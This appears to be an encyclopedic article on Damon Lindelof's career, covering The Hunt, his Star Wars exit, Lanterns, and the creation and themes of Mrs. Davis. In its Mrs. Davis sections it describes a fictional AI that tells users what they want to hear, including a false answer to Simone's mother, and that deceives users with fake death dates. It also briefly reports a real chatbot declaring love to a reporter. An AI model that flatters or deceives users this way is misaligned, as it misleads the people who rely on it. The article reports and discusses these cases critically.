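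*World War Z* was an international hit. That summer Lindelof told Vulture that once a film costs more than $100 million, "you have to save the world". The Dish's *Why Hollywood Is Always Saving The World* (2013) quoted his remarks that a writer then has to begin with a portal to close, a bomb to defuse or a cure to find, and has little freedom after that. He admitted that he had supplied plenty of this kind of spectacle himself. *World War Z* also ends with a medical breakthrough, a vaccine that makes healthy people seem ill so that zombies ignore them. But the rewritten ending follows one man in a corridor, and audiences did not seem to miss the battle it replaced.

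*Tomorrowland* (2015) was closer to a project of his own. He devised the story with the director, Brad Bird, and Jeff Jensen, a journalist known for his elaborate theories about *Lost*, and wrote the screenplay with Bird. In the film, a machine sends out visions of the end of the world, and people resign themselves to the disaster instead of preventing it. By most estimates, Disney lost more than $100 million on the film. Lindelof has not had a writing credit on a film that expensive since, though by then he was also busy with *The Leftovers*.

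### *The Hunt*

His next film, *The Hunt*, cost about $14 million. He wrote it with Nick Cuse, and it was directed by Craig Zobel, who had directed "International Assassin" for *The Leftovers*. In the film, a group of rich liberals kidnap conservatives and hunt them for sport. The group had once joked about such a hunt in private messages, and lost their jobs when the messages leaked and conspiracy theorists believed them. They hold a real hunt as revenge. One of their victims, Crystal, played by Betty Gilpin, is much better at killing than they are, and tells them that they have taken the wrong woman. Gilpin first worked with Lindelof on this film and later starred in *Mrs. Davis*.

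Universal planned to release the film on September 27, 2019. In early August, gunmen killed more than 30 people in El Paso, Texas, and Dayton, Ohio, and the studio suspended its advertising. Conservative commentators then attacked the film as a fantasy about murdering people like them. On August 9, President Trump wrote on Twitter that a coming film, which he did not name, was meant to "inflame and cause chaos". Universal withdrew the film the next day.

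Hardly any of the people complaining about The Hunt could have seen it. They assumed that the film sided with the hunters, but Lindelof and Cuse had made the hunters the villains and let one of the hunted beat them. The writers also mocked the victims' conspiracy theories, so a conservative who had seen the film might still have disliked it for that. The row resembled the film's plot, in which people act on a rumor about a hunt and make things worse.

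Universal finally released *The Hunt* on March 13, 2020, and used the controversy in its advertising. Within a week the pandemic had closed most American cinemas, and the studio put the film online to rent. Critics gave it mixed reviews, but many praised Gilpin. It made only about $5 million in its opening weekend, but many people were already staying at home, so nobody can say how it would have done the previous September.

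### Fired from *Star Wars*

Lindelof has loved *Star Wars* since he saw the first film at age four, on his father's lap. In October 2022 Deadline reported that he was co-writing a new film in the series, which Sharmeen Obaid-Chinoy would direct. Gizmodo's *Damon Lindelof Is Developing a Star Wars Film* described the news as surprising, because he had always talked about the series as a fan and had seemed afraid to write for it.

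The collaboration was over by the following spring. Rebel Force Radio's *Damon Lindelof Exits STAR WARS* quoted a report by Above the Line that he and his co-writer, Justin Britt-Gibson, delivered a draft in mid-February 2023 and parted from the project a few days later. If those dates are right, Lindelof was already off the film when SlashFilm asked him about it at the South by Southwest festival in March, though the public did not yet know. He said the film was extremely difficult, for reasons he couldn't go into, and that "if it can't be great, it shouldn't exist". He added that someone who reveres a thing that much should perhaps be eating instead of cooking.

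Above the Line broke the news of Lindelof's exit from *Star Wars* on March 20. A day later, Variety named Steven Knight, the creator of *Peaky Blinders*, as the new writer, according to CinemaBlend's *Following Damon Lindelof’s Star Wars Exit, His Replacement Has Already Been Found*. In April, Lucasfilm, which makes the *Star Wars* films, announced that Daisy Ridley would return as Rey, the heroine of the most recent trilogy, in a story about a new generation of Jedi. That month, Lindelof told Esquire that he had joined *Star Wars* and "was asked to leave", but would happily try again.

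Lindelof gave a fuller account on the podcast *House of R* in May 2026. He said that Lucasfilm had asked him what a *Star Wars* film should be and hired him because of his answer, and that "two years later, I was fired". He had wanted to put the fans' argument into the story, with one side attached to the past and the other determined to revise it. He called this "the Protestant Reformation inside Star Wars".

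Lindelof said that the idea "didn't work", but also that Lucasfilm seemed to like the premise and that the problem was how slowly the writing went. TheWrap's *Damon Lindelof Admits the Rey ‘Star Wars’ Movie He Was Fired From* (2026) quoted some of the questions that held him up, such as how the story related to the last film and whether it would begin a new trilogy. He could settle questions like these himself on *Watchmen*, but the answers for the Star Wars film affected every film that might follow.

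Some evidence supports his view that the problem was larger than his script. Gizmodo's *Damon Lindelof Equates His ‘Star Wars’ Firing to the Franchise’s Biggest Issue* (2026) noted that none of the three films Lucasfilm announced in April 2023 had made any significant public progress in three years, including the Rey film, which had gone to a different writer. That doesn't show his draft was good, and Lindelof did not say it was.

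### *Lanterns*

Lindelof's most recent series, *Lanterns*, also belongs to a franchise, the connected films and series that James Gunn and Peter Safran oversee at DC Studios. HBO showed its eight episodes between August and October 4, 2026. Green Lanterns are an interstellar police force whose members get their powers from a ring. The series follows the veteran Hal Jordan (Kyle Chandler) and his trainee John Stewart (Aaron Pierre) in a small Nebraska town. Somebody kills Hal, and the finale reveals that it was his girlfriend, the local sheriff, protecting her son. John takes over Hal's ring.

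Lindelof shares the creator credit with the comics writer Tom King and Chris Mundy. King had pitched the idea of a police drama to Gunn and Safran, and in 2024 the three creators wrote the pilot and the series bible together. Mundy, who had run the crime drama *Ozark*, was the showrunner, and Lindelof has a writing credit on four of the eight episodes.

The A.V. Club's *Whose show is Lanterns anyway?* (2026) argued that it is a mistake to treat *Lanterns* as Lindelof's, which people tend to do because he is the best known of the three. Lindelof's own series are earnest, but earnestness is not the main tone of *Lanterns*, which is serious about being a cop show, as King had intended. The division of labor supports that reading, since the basic idea was King's and Mundy had the final say.

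Nick Schager, interviewing Lindelof for The Daily Beast's *TV Mastermind Takes Us Inside HBO Hit’s Bombshell Finale*, called the first season of *Lanterns* "sterling" and said it gave the whole franchise new hope. Hal's death was harder for fans of the comics to accept, and the writers had asked viewers to be patient until the finale. GamesRadar+'s *Lanterns writer Damon Lindelof says adaptations shouldn't just copy the source material* quoted Lindelof's defense of such changes from a conversation with The Hollywood Reporter. He said that anyone who takes on a well-known property shows some hubris, but that source material is supposed to change and that there is "almost a responsibility to take risks". He had taken much the same view of prequels when he worked on *Prometheus*. His argument is a good answer to people who want a copy, but a fan could agree with it and still think that killing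 Hal was the wrong change.

In April 2026, Lindelof joined more than 1,000 people in the industry in signing an open letter against Paramount's merger with Warner Bros. Discovery, HBO's owner. In a post reprinted in AllYourScreens' *Damon Lindelof On Why He Signed That Open Letter*, he wrote that he signed because mergers mean fewer films and series, and so fewer jobs for crews.

Writers were already exploring ideas for a second season of *Lanterns* when the first ended, but HBO had not ordered one, according to The Express Tribune's *Damon Lindelof confirms ‘Lanterns’ Season 2 is being explored by writers* (2026). Lindelof plans to have no creative role in it. He told The Daily Beast that he knew nothing about the story, although he was working on his next HBO project on the same studio lot. If HBO orders a second season, *Lanterns* will be the first series he co-created to continue without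 him.

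## How did Lindelof come to co-create Mrs. Davis, and what did he say about AI?

After *Watchmen*, Lindelof decided to stop running television series. In Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Pits a Nun vs. a God-like AI*, he compared himself to an athlete who retires and becomes a coach, and said he wanted a partner who would take the lead. According to Next TV's *'Mrs. Davis' Hatched From 'Creative Blind Date'*, he also feared telling the same story over and over. He had some reason to, because *Lost*, *The Leftovers* and *Watchmen* all begin with a disaster and follow the people it leaves behind. He kept to the decision on *Lanterns*, where Chris Mundy was the showrunner.

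### A script about nuns

Golden Globes' *Mrs. Davis* reported that Tara Hernandez, Lindelof's co-creator, had sent Warner Bros. a script about a nun, and that the studio introduced them because he was looking for new writers to work with. She had spent years on the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and its prequel, *Young Sheldon*.

Her spec script, unlike either of them, took place after an apocalypse and followed nuns caring for children who had dates stamped on the soles of their feet. Lindelof told Friedtanzer (2023) that a story about dying children should have been depressing, but this one was funny and weird, and he wanted to know who had written it. In WVXU's NPR interview *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof on creating the Peacock series 'Mrs. Davis'*, Hernandez said the invitation to meet him felt like a joke. She chose nuns because she liked writing about people with a passion. The physicists'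 passion was science, and she wanted to understand women who had committed themselves completely to God.

Hernandez's sitcom experience appealed to Lindelof as much as the script did. He said that many writers want to break television's formula without ever having learned it. He had learned it on *Nash Bridges* and *Crossing Jordan* before he made *Lost*, and he thought she was ready to do the same.

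### An app that tells people what to do

The AI came later. In early 2020, when the pandemic had closed the writers' rooms, Lindelof and Hernandez talked on the phone while they walked their dogs. They worried about whether to disinfect their groceries or wear a mask to the mailbox, and Hernandez said she wished an app could tell them what to do. Lindelof recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *The creators of 'Mrs. Davis' have a radical idea for AI* (2023) that he wished for one too but would not have trusted it, because the apps on his phone were there to sell him things. He and Hernandez began to ask what a benevolent app would look like.

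Lindelof said they connected the app to the nun within half an hour. People normally ask a church, a rabbi or an imam how to live, so an app that answered that question well would compete with religion, and a nun was the obvious person to fight it. In a 2024 podcast interview, Peabody Awards' *WDTB EPISODE 1, DAMON LINDELOF*, he compared this competition to Amazon putting bookstores out of business.

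Two reports give a different order of events, but they are probably mistaken. Next TV wrote that Lindelof first read a script for *Mrs. Davis* itself, and Hunter, in *Nuns invade SXSW*, wrote that Hernandez already had a pilot about a nun and an AI. Next TV quotes Lindelof describing a script that should have been horrifying but was weird and funny, and he said almost the same thing to Friedtanzer about the dying children. Both creators also describe the phone calls as the source of the AI.

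### Hernandez takes charge

Lindelof and Hernandez wrote the pilot on spec. Lindelof told SlashFilm that they also prepared a presentation covering the course of the whole series, a possible ending for the first season and ideas for later seasons. He had done nothing like this for *Lost*. Susan Rovner, who had been developing the project with them at Warner Bros., moved to NBCUniversal and outbid other buyers for the show on behalf of Peacock, the company's streaming service. Peacock ordered ten episodes, but the final series has eight.

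Hernandez was a first-time showrunner. Lindelof said on the Peabody Awards podcast that she ran the series on her own, and that he was grateful to sit in somebody else's writers' room after about two decades. In Lussier's *How Damon Lindelof and Tara Hernandez Found the Line With Mrs. Davis*, he said the eight or nine writers got homework, such as deciding where the Holy Grail had ended up (in the finished series, it is inside a sperm whale). They kept an answer if it caught everyone's attention, then worked out how the Grail could have got there.

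These descriptions come from people promoting their own work, but the credits support the claim that Lindelof stepped back. He has a writing credit on three of the eight episodes, whereas on *The Leftovers* and *Watchmen* he had one on nearly every episode. He still did much to shape the story, since he wrote the first and last episodes with Hernandez. He wrote the third with Alberto Roldán. He was certain that Betty Gilpin, whom he knew from *The Hunt*, should play the nun. She became available when Netflix canceled her wrestling comedy *GLOW*.

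### What happens in the series

Sister Simone (Gilpin) lives in a convent outside Reno, Nevada, and exposes magicians' tricks. Almost everyone else talks to Mrs. Davis, an AI that has ended war and famine. It sends users on quests and rewards them with "wings", a badge that other people can see. Some users agree to die on a set date in return for wings.

Simone blames the AI for the death of her father, who was a magician, and refuses to speak to it. It reaches her through other people, who repeat what they hear in their earbuds. It offers her a deal through a schoolteacher: if she finds and destroys the Holy Grail, the AI will delete itself. She sets off with her ex-boyfriend Wiley, who leads a resistance group. She is also literally married to Jesus, who is called Jay, and visits him in a restaurant outside the ordinary world, where he makes falafel.

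The audience never hears the AI's voice. Lindelof told WVXU that the writers were thinking of Moses, who comes back and tells people what God has said. Lindelof does not want to know what the AI sounds like, while Hernandez believes that each user hears whatever voice they need.

The plot of *Mrs. Davis* is full of clichés on purpose. Lindelof reasoned that a program built to give people what they want would keep returning to familiar stories, and the search for the Grail is among the most familiar. He also admitted that he had often relied on a hero who is "the chosen one". In the show, the AI tells all its users that they are chosen. The series opens with knights attacking a convent in 1307, a scene described in the script as excessively violent, and later reveals that this was a Super Bowl commercial for sneakers. The first episode also jokes about *Lost* by including a hatch and a scientist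 stranded on an island.

In the finale, Simone meets Joy, the programmer who created the AI. It began as an app for the restaurant chain Buffalo Wild Wings, which explains the wings, but grew beyond Joy's control. Wiley keeps his appointment to die and learns that the AI never intended to kill him. The date was a trick to make people value their lives. Simone drinks from the Grail, which destroys it and means she will never see Jay again. The AI keeps its promise and shuts down, the world erupts into chaos, and Simone and Wiley ride away together.

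Lindelof said in 2024 that *Mrs. Davis* gives a nun the choice of whether to kill God. She chooses, but the story ends before it is clear whether people are better off. The series does resolve its mysteries, and Lindelof told Collider that the first four episodes create them and the last four solve them. An eight-episode series could follow that plan, but *Lost* could not while ABC refused to set an end date.

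### A program called Larry Bel-Air

The writers used a program to produce the episode titles, which include "Mother of Mercy: The Call of the Horse" and "A Great Place to Drink to Gain Control of Your Drink". Weiss described the program as rudimentary in *'Mrs. Davis' writers created their own AI algorithm* and reported that it had supposedly named itself Larry Bel-Air.

Golden Globes reported that a doctoral student at MIT designed the program, and that the makers of the series then corrupted it so that the titles would sound less human. The titles therefore show what the writers thought an AI should sound like, and are poor evidence of what AI could do at the time.

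Hernandez said the writers had finished the scripts before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and joked that they would have got nothing done otherwise. By the show's release in April 2023, reporters were asking interview questions written by ChatGPT. Johnston tried this in *Mrs. Davis Has Something Important to Say About the Dangers of AI* and found that ChatGPT kept calling the series a "multigenerational family drama".

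### Reception

Most reviews were good. Metacritic gave the series 78 out of 100, close to its score for the second season of *The Leftovers*. The Los Angeles Times columnist watched all eight episodes as fast as possible and praised the writers for understanding why people let apps into their lives. The columnist was writing a book about the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines during the Industrial Revolution, and saw Simone as one of them. In the columnist's view, the Luddites objected to what particular machines were doing to their work rather than fearing machines they didn't understand, and Simone has equally specific reasons for wanting the AI gone.

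In Primetimer's *Peacock's Mrs. Davis Tries to Zany Up Our Boring Dystopia*, Clayton Purdom was less convinced. He liked the finale and thought the series had a fresh idea about AI, that it would be boring and coddle people. But he asked whether anything in the story could matter if every plot turn was a knowing cliché. The New York Times also wished the series took itself more seriously.

Purdom's objection is fair. Blaming the AI explains why the plot is stale, but viewers still have to watch it. The series is stronger when Simone has something to lose that the AI did not invent, such as her marriage to Jay or her bad relationship with her mother, and the finale he praised makes good use of both.

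Peacock entered *Mrs. Davis* for the Emmys as a limited series, and it received one nomination, for sound editing. In May 2023 there were no plans for a second season. Hernandez had said any further episodes would have to be about something else, because the Grail story was finished.

### An AI that wants to be loved

Lindelof made most of his public remarks about AI at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2023 and in interviews around the show's release that April. He explained the idea behind the series at greatest length in the WVXU interview of April 23. He said that AI in fiction only ever gets hold of the nuclear codes and then wipes out or enslaves humanity, and that he could not see why it would want to. He and Hernandez found it more interesting to imagine an AI that wants what people want, to be seen and loved, and that gives them what it thinks they want.

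He added that reality had started to catch up when ChatGPT told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. The chatbot was actually Microsoft's Bing, but the example shows what interested Lindelof. People may be glad to hear a machine say it loves them, which makes such a machine a stranger problem than one armed with missiles.

He described the same danger in several other remarks. He told Rotten Tomatoes, for *Betty Gilpin & Co. on Deciphering Mrs. Davis*, that an algorithm can only "tell you what it thinks you want to hear". In the series, for example, Simone's mother suspects that Simone helped her father fake his death, and she asks the AI. It falsely says yes because her mother refuses to believe the truth.

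He asked Den of Geek how close the world was to an AI that says it is Jesus. He found it scary that such a chatbot could draw on all of scripture to tell people what Jesus would do in their situation. Believers would trust a program as they normally trust only God, and it would have a strong incentive to keep them happy.

At South by Southwest, Lindelof told SlashFilm that streaming services can learn about viewers from where they pause and what they rewind, and that an algorithm deciding what he likes "scares" him. He gave the Los Angeles Times a similar explanation for the many magicians in *Mrs. Davis*. A magician can "force" a card, making a volunteer pick it while believing the choice was free, and Lindelof wondered whether algorithms do this to everyone.

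### "Idiots"

He also thought that the chatbots of 2023 were stupid. In a March interview with The Hollywood Reporter, which Weiss quoted, he said that chatbots "instantly reveal themselves to be idiots" when asked for anything outside their programming, and he wondered whether this undermined the idea of the series. In April he told Johnston that AI was "really stupid". He thought people could build an AI that was very good at *Jeopardy!* or the bar exam, but that this did not make it intelligent.

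His example was already weak, because OpenAI's GPT-4, which wasn't built to take bar exams, passed a simulated one in March 2023. By late 2026 the general claim was badly out of date, since AI agents could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

His worry about flattery still applies, because it never depended on chatbots being stupid. A more capable program can learn more about its users and flatter them more convincingly. *Mrs. Davis*, in which a restaurant app takes over the world, suggests that a program doesn't have to be intelligent to have power over people. If so, the remarks about stupidity weren't reassuring even in 2023.

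### Where the remarks pull apart

Lindelof imagined an AI that wants to be loved, but told the Los Angeles Times on April 20 that ChatGPT "doesn't want anything. We want things." This is not quite a contradiction, since one is a fictional character and the other a real product. But he blurred that difference when he treated the chatbot's declaration of love as a sign that reality was catching up with the series.

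Lindelof changed his position more clearly on whether writers should use AI. In the same Los Angeles Times interview, he compared AI to a hammer, which can build a house or bash someone's head in, and said he was open to using ChatGPT to suggest ideas in a writers' room. He and Hernandez had also typed words such as "nun" and "resistance" into an image generator to make a promotional video, according to WFAE's *Striking Hollywood scribes ponder AI in the writer's room* (2023).

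In May the Writers Guild went on strike, partly to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. About a week later, Lindelof gave Haddon a much harsher view of AI for *Why AI Is the Most Important Issue in the Writers' Strike*. He compared AI to caffeine pills taken the night before a test, a shortcut that would damage the slow work of making a story feel authentic. AIs do not feel, he said, but "plagiarize and synthesize feeling". He also said that "the rise of AI is the fall of original ideas", since Hollywood already relied on sequels and adaptations and was now adopting a tool that drew on existing stories.

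The strike probably explains much of the change. In April he was promoting a comedy, and in May his union was fighting over writers' jobs. He had already argued in April that an AI cannot taste a cheeseburger, so it can only copy the world's best one after a human has made it. By May he was less willing to let writers experiment with AI, though he did not call for a complete ban. He said that Pandora's box was open, but people could still choose how far to open it.

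He was just as divided about whether AI should be turned off. At South by Southwest he had told Hunter that he was "cautiously entertained" by AI, and that people need technology but also need someone to push back against it. In April he said that he and Hernandez had invented Simone because somebody had to decide whether the AI should stay on, and that he really hoped she would turn it off. By the 2024 Peabody Awards podcast he was also curious about AI's benefits. He said he would embrace a chatbot if it could make people feel better about existing and judged them less than religious institutions do, which comes close to endorsing Mrs. Davis. He still worried that people were handing more and more decisions to algorithms, and could only hope that the algorithms were acting in their interests.

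In March 2025, more than 400 people in the arts asked the White House not to weaken copyright protection to benefit AI companies, as Mouriquand reported in *More than 400 artists send letter to Trump over AI companies* (2025). *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google* lists Lindelof and Cord Jefferson, his co-writer on *Watchmen*, among the supporters. The letter fits what Lindelof said about plagiarism during the strike. In Sloane's *Kyle Chandler, Aaron Pierre and Damon Lindelof Shine The Lanterns On HBO*, where he promoted *Lanterns* in August 2026, he talked about superheroes and how to end a mystery but did not mention AI.
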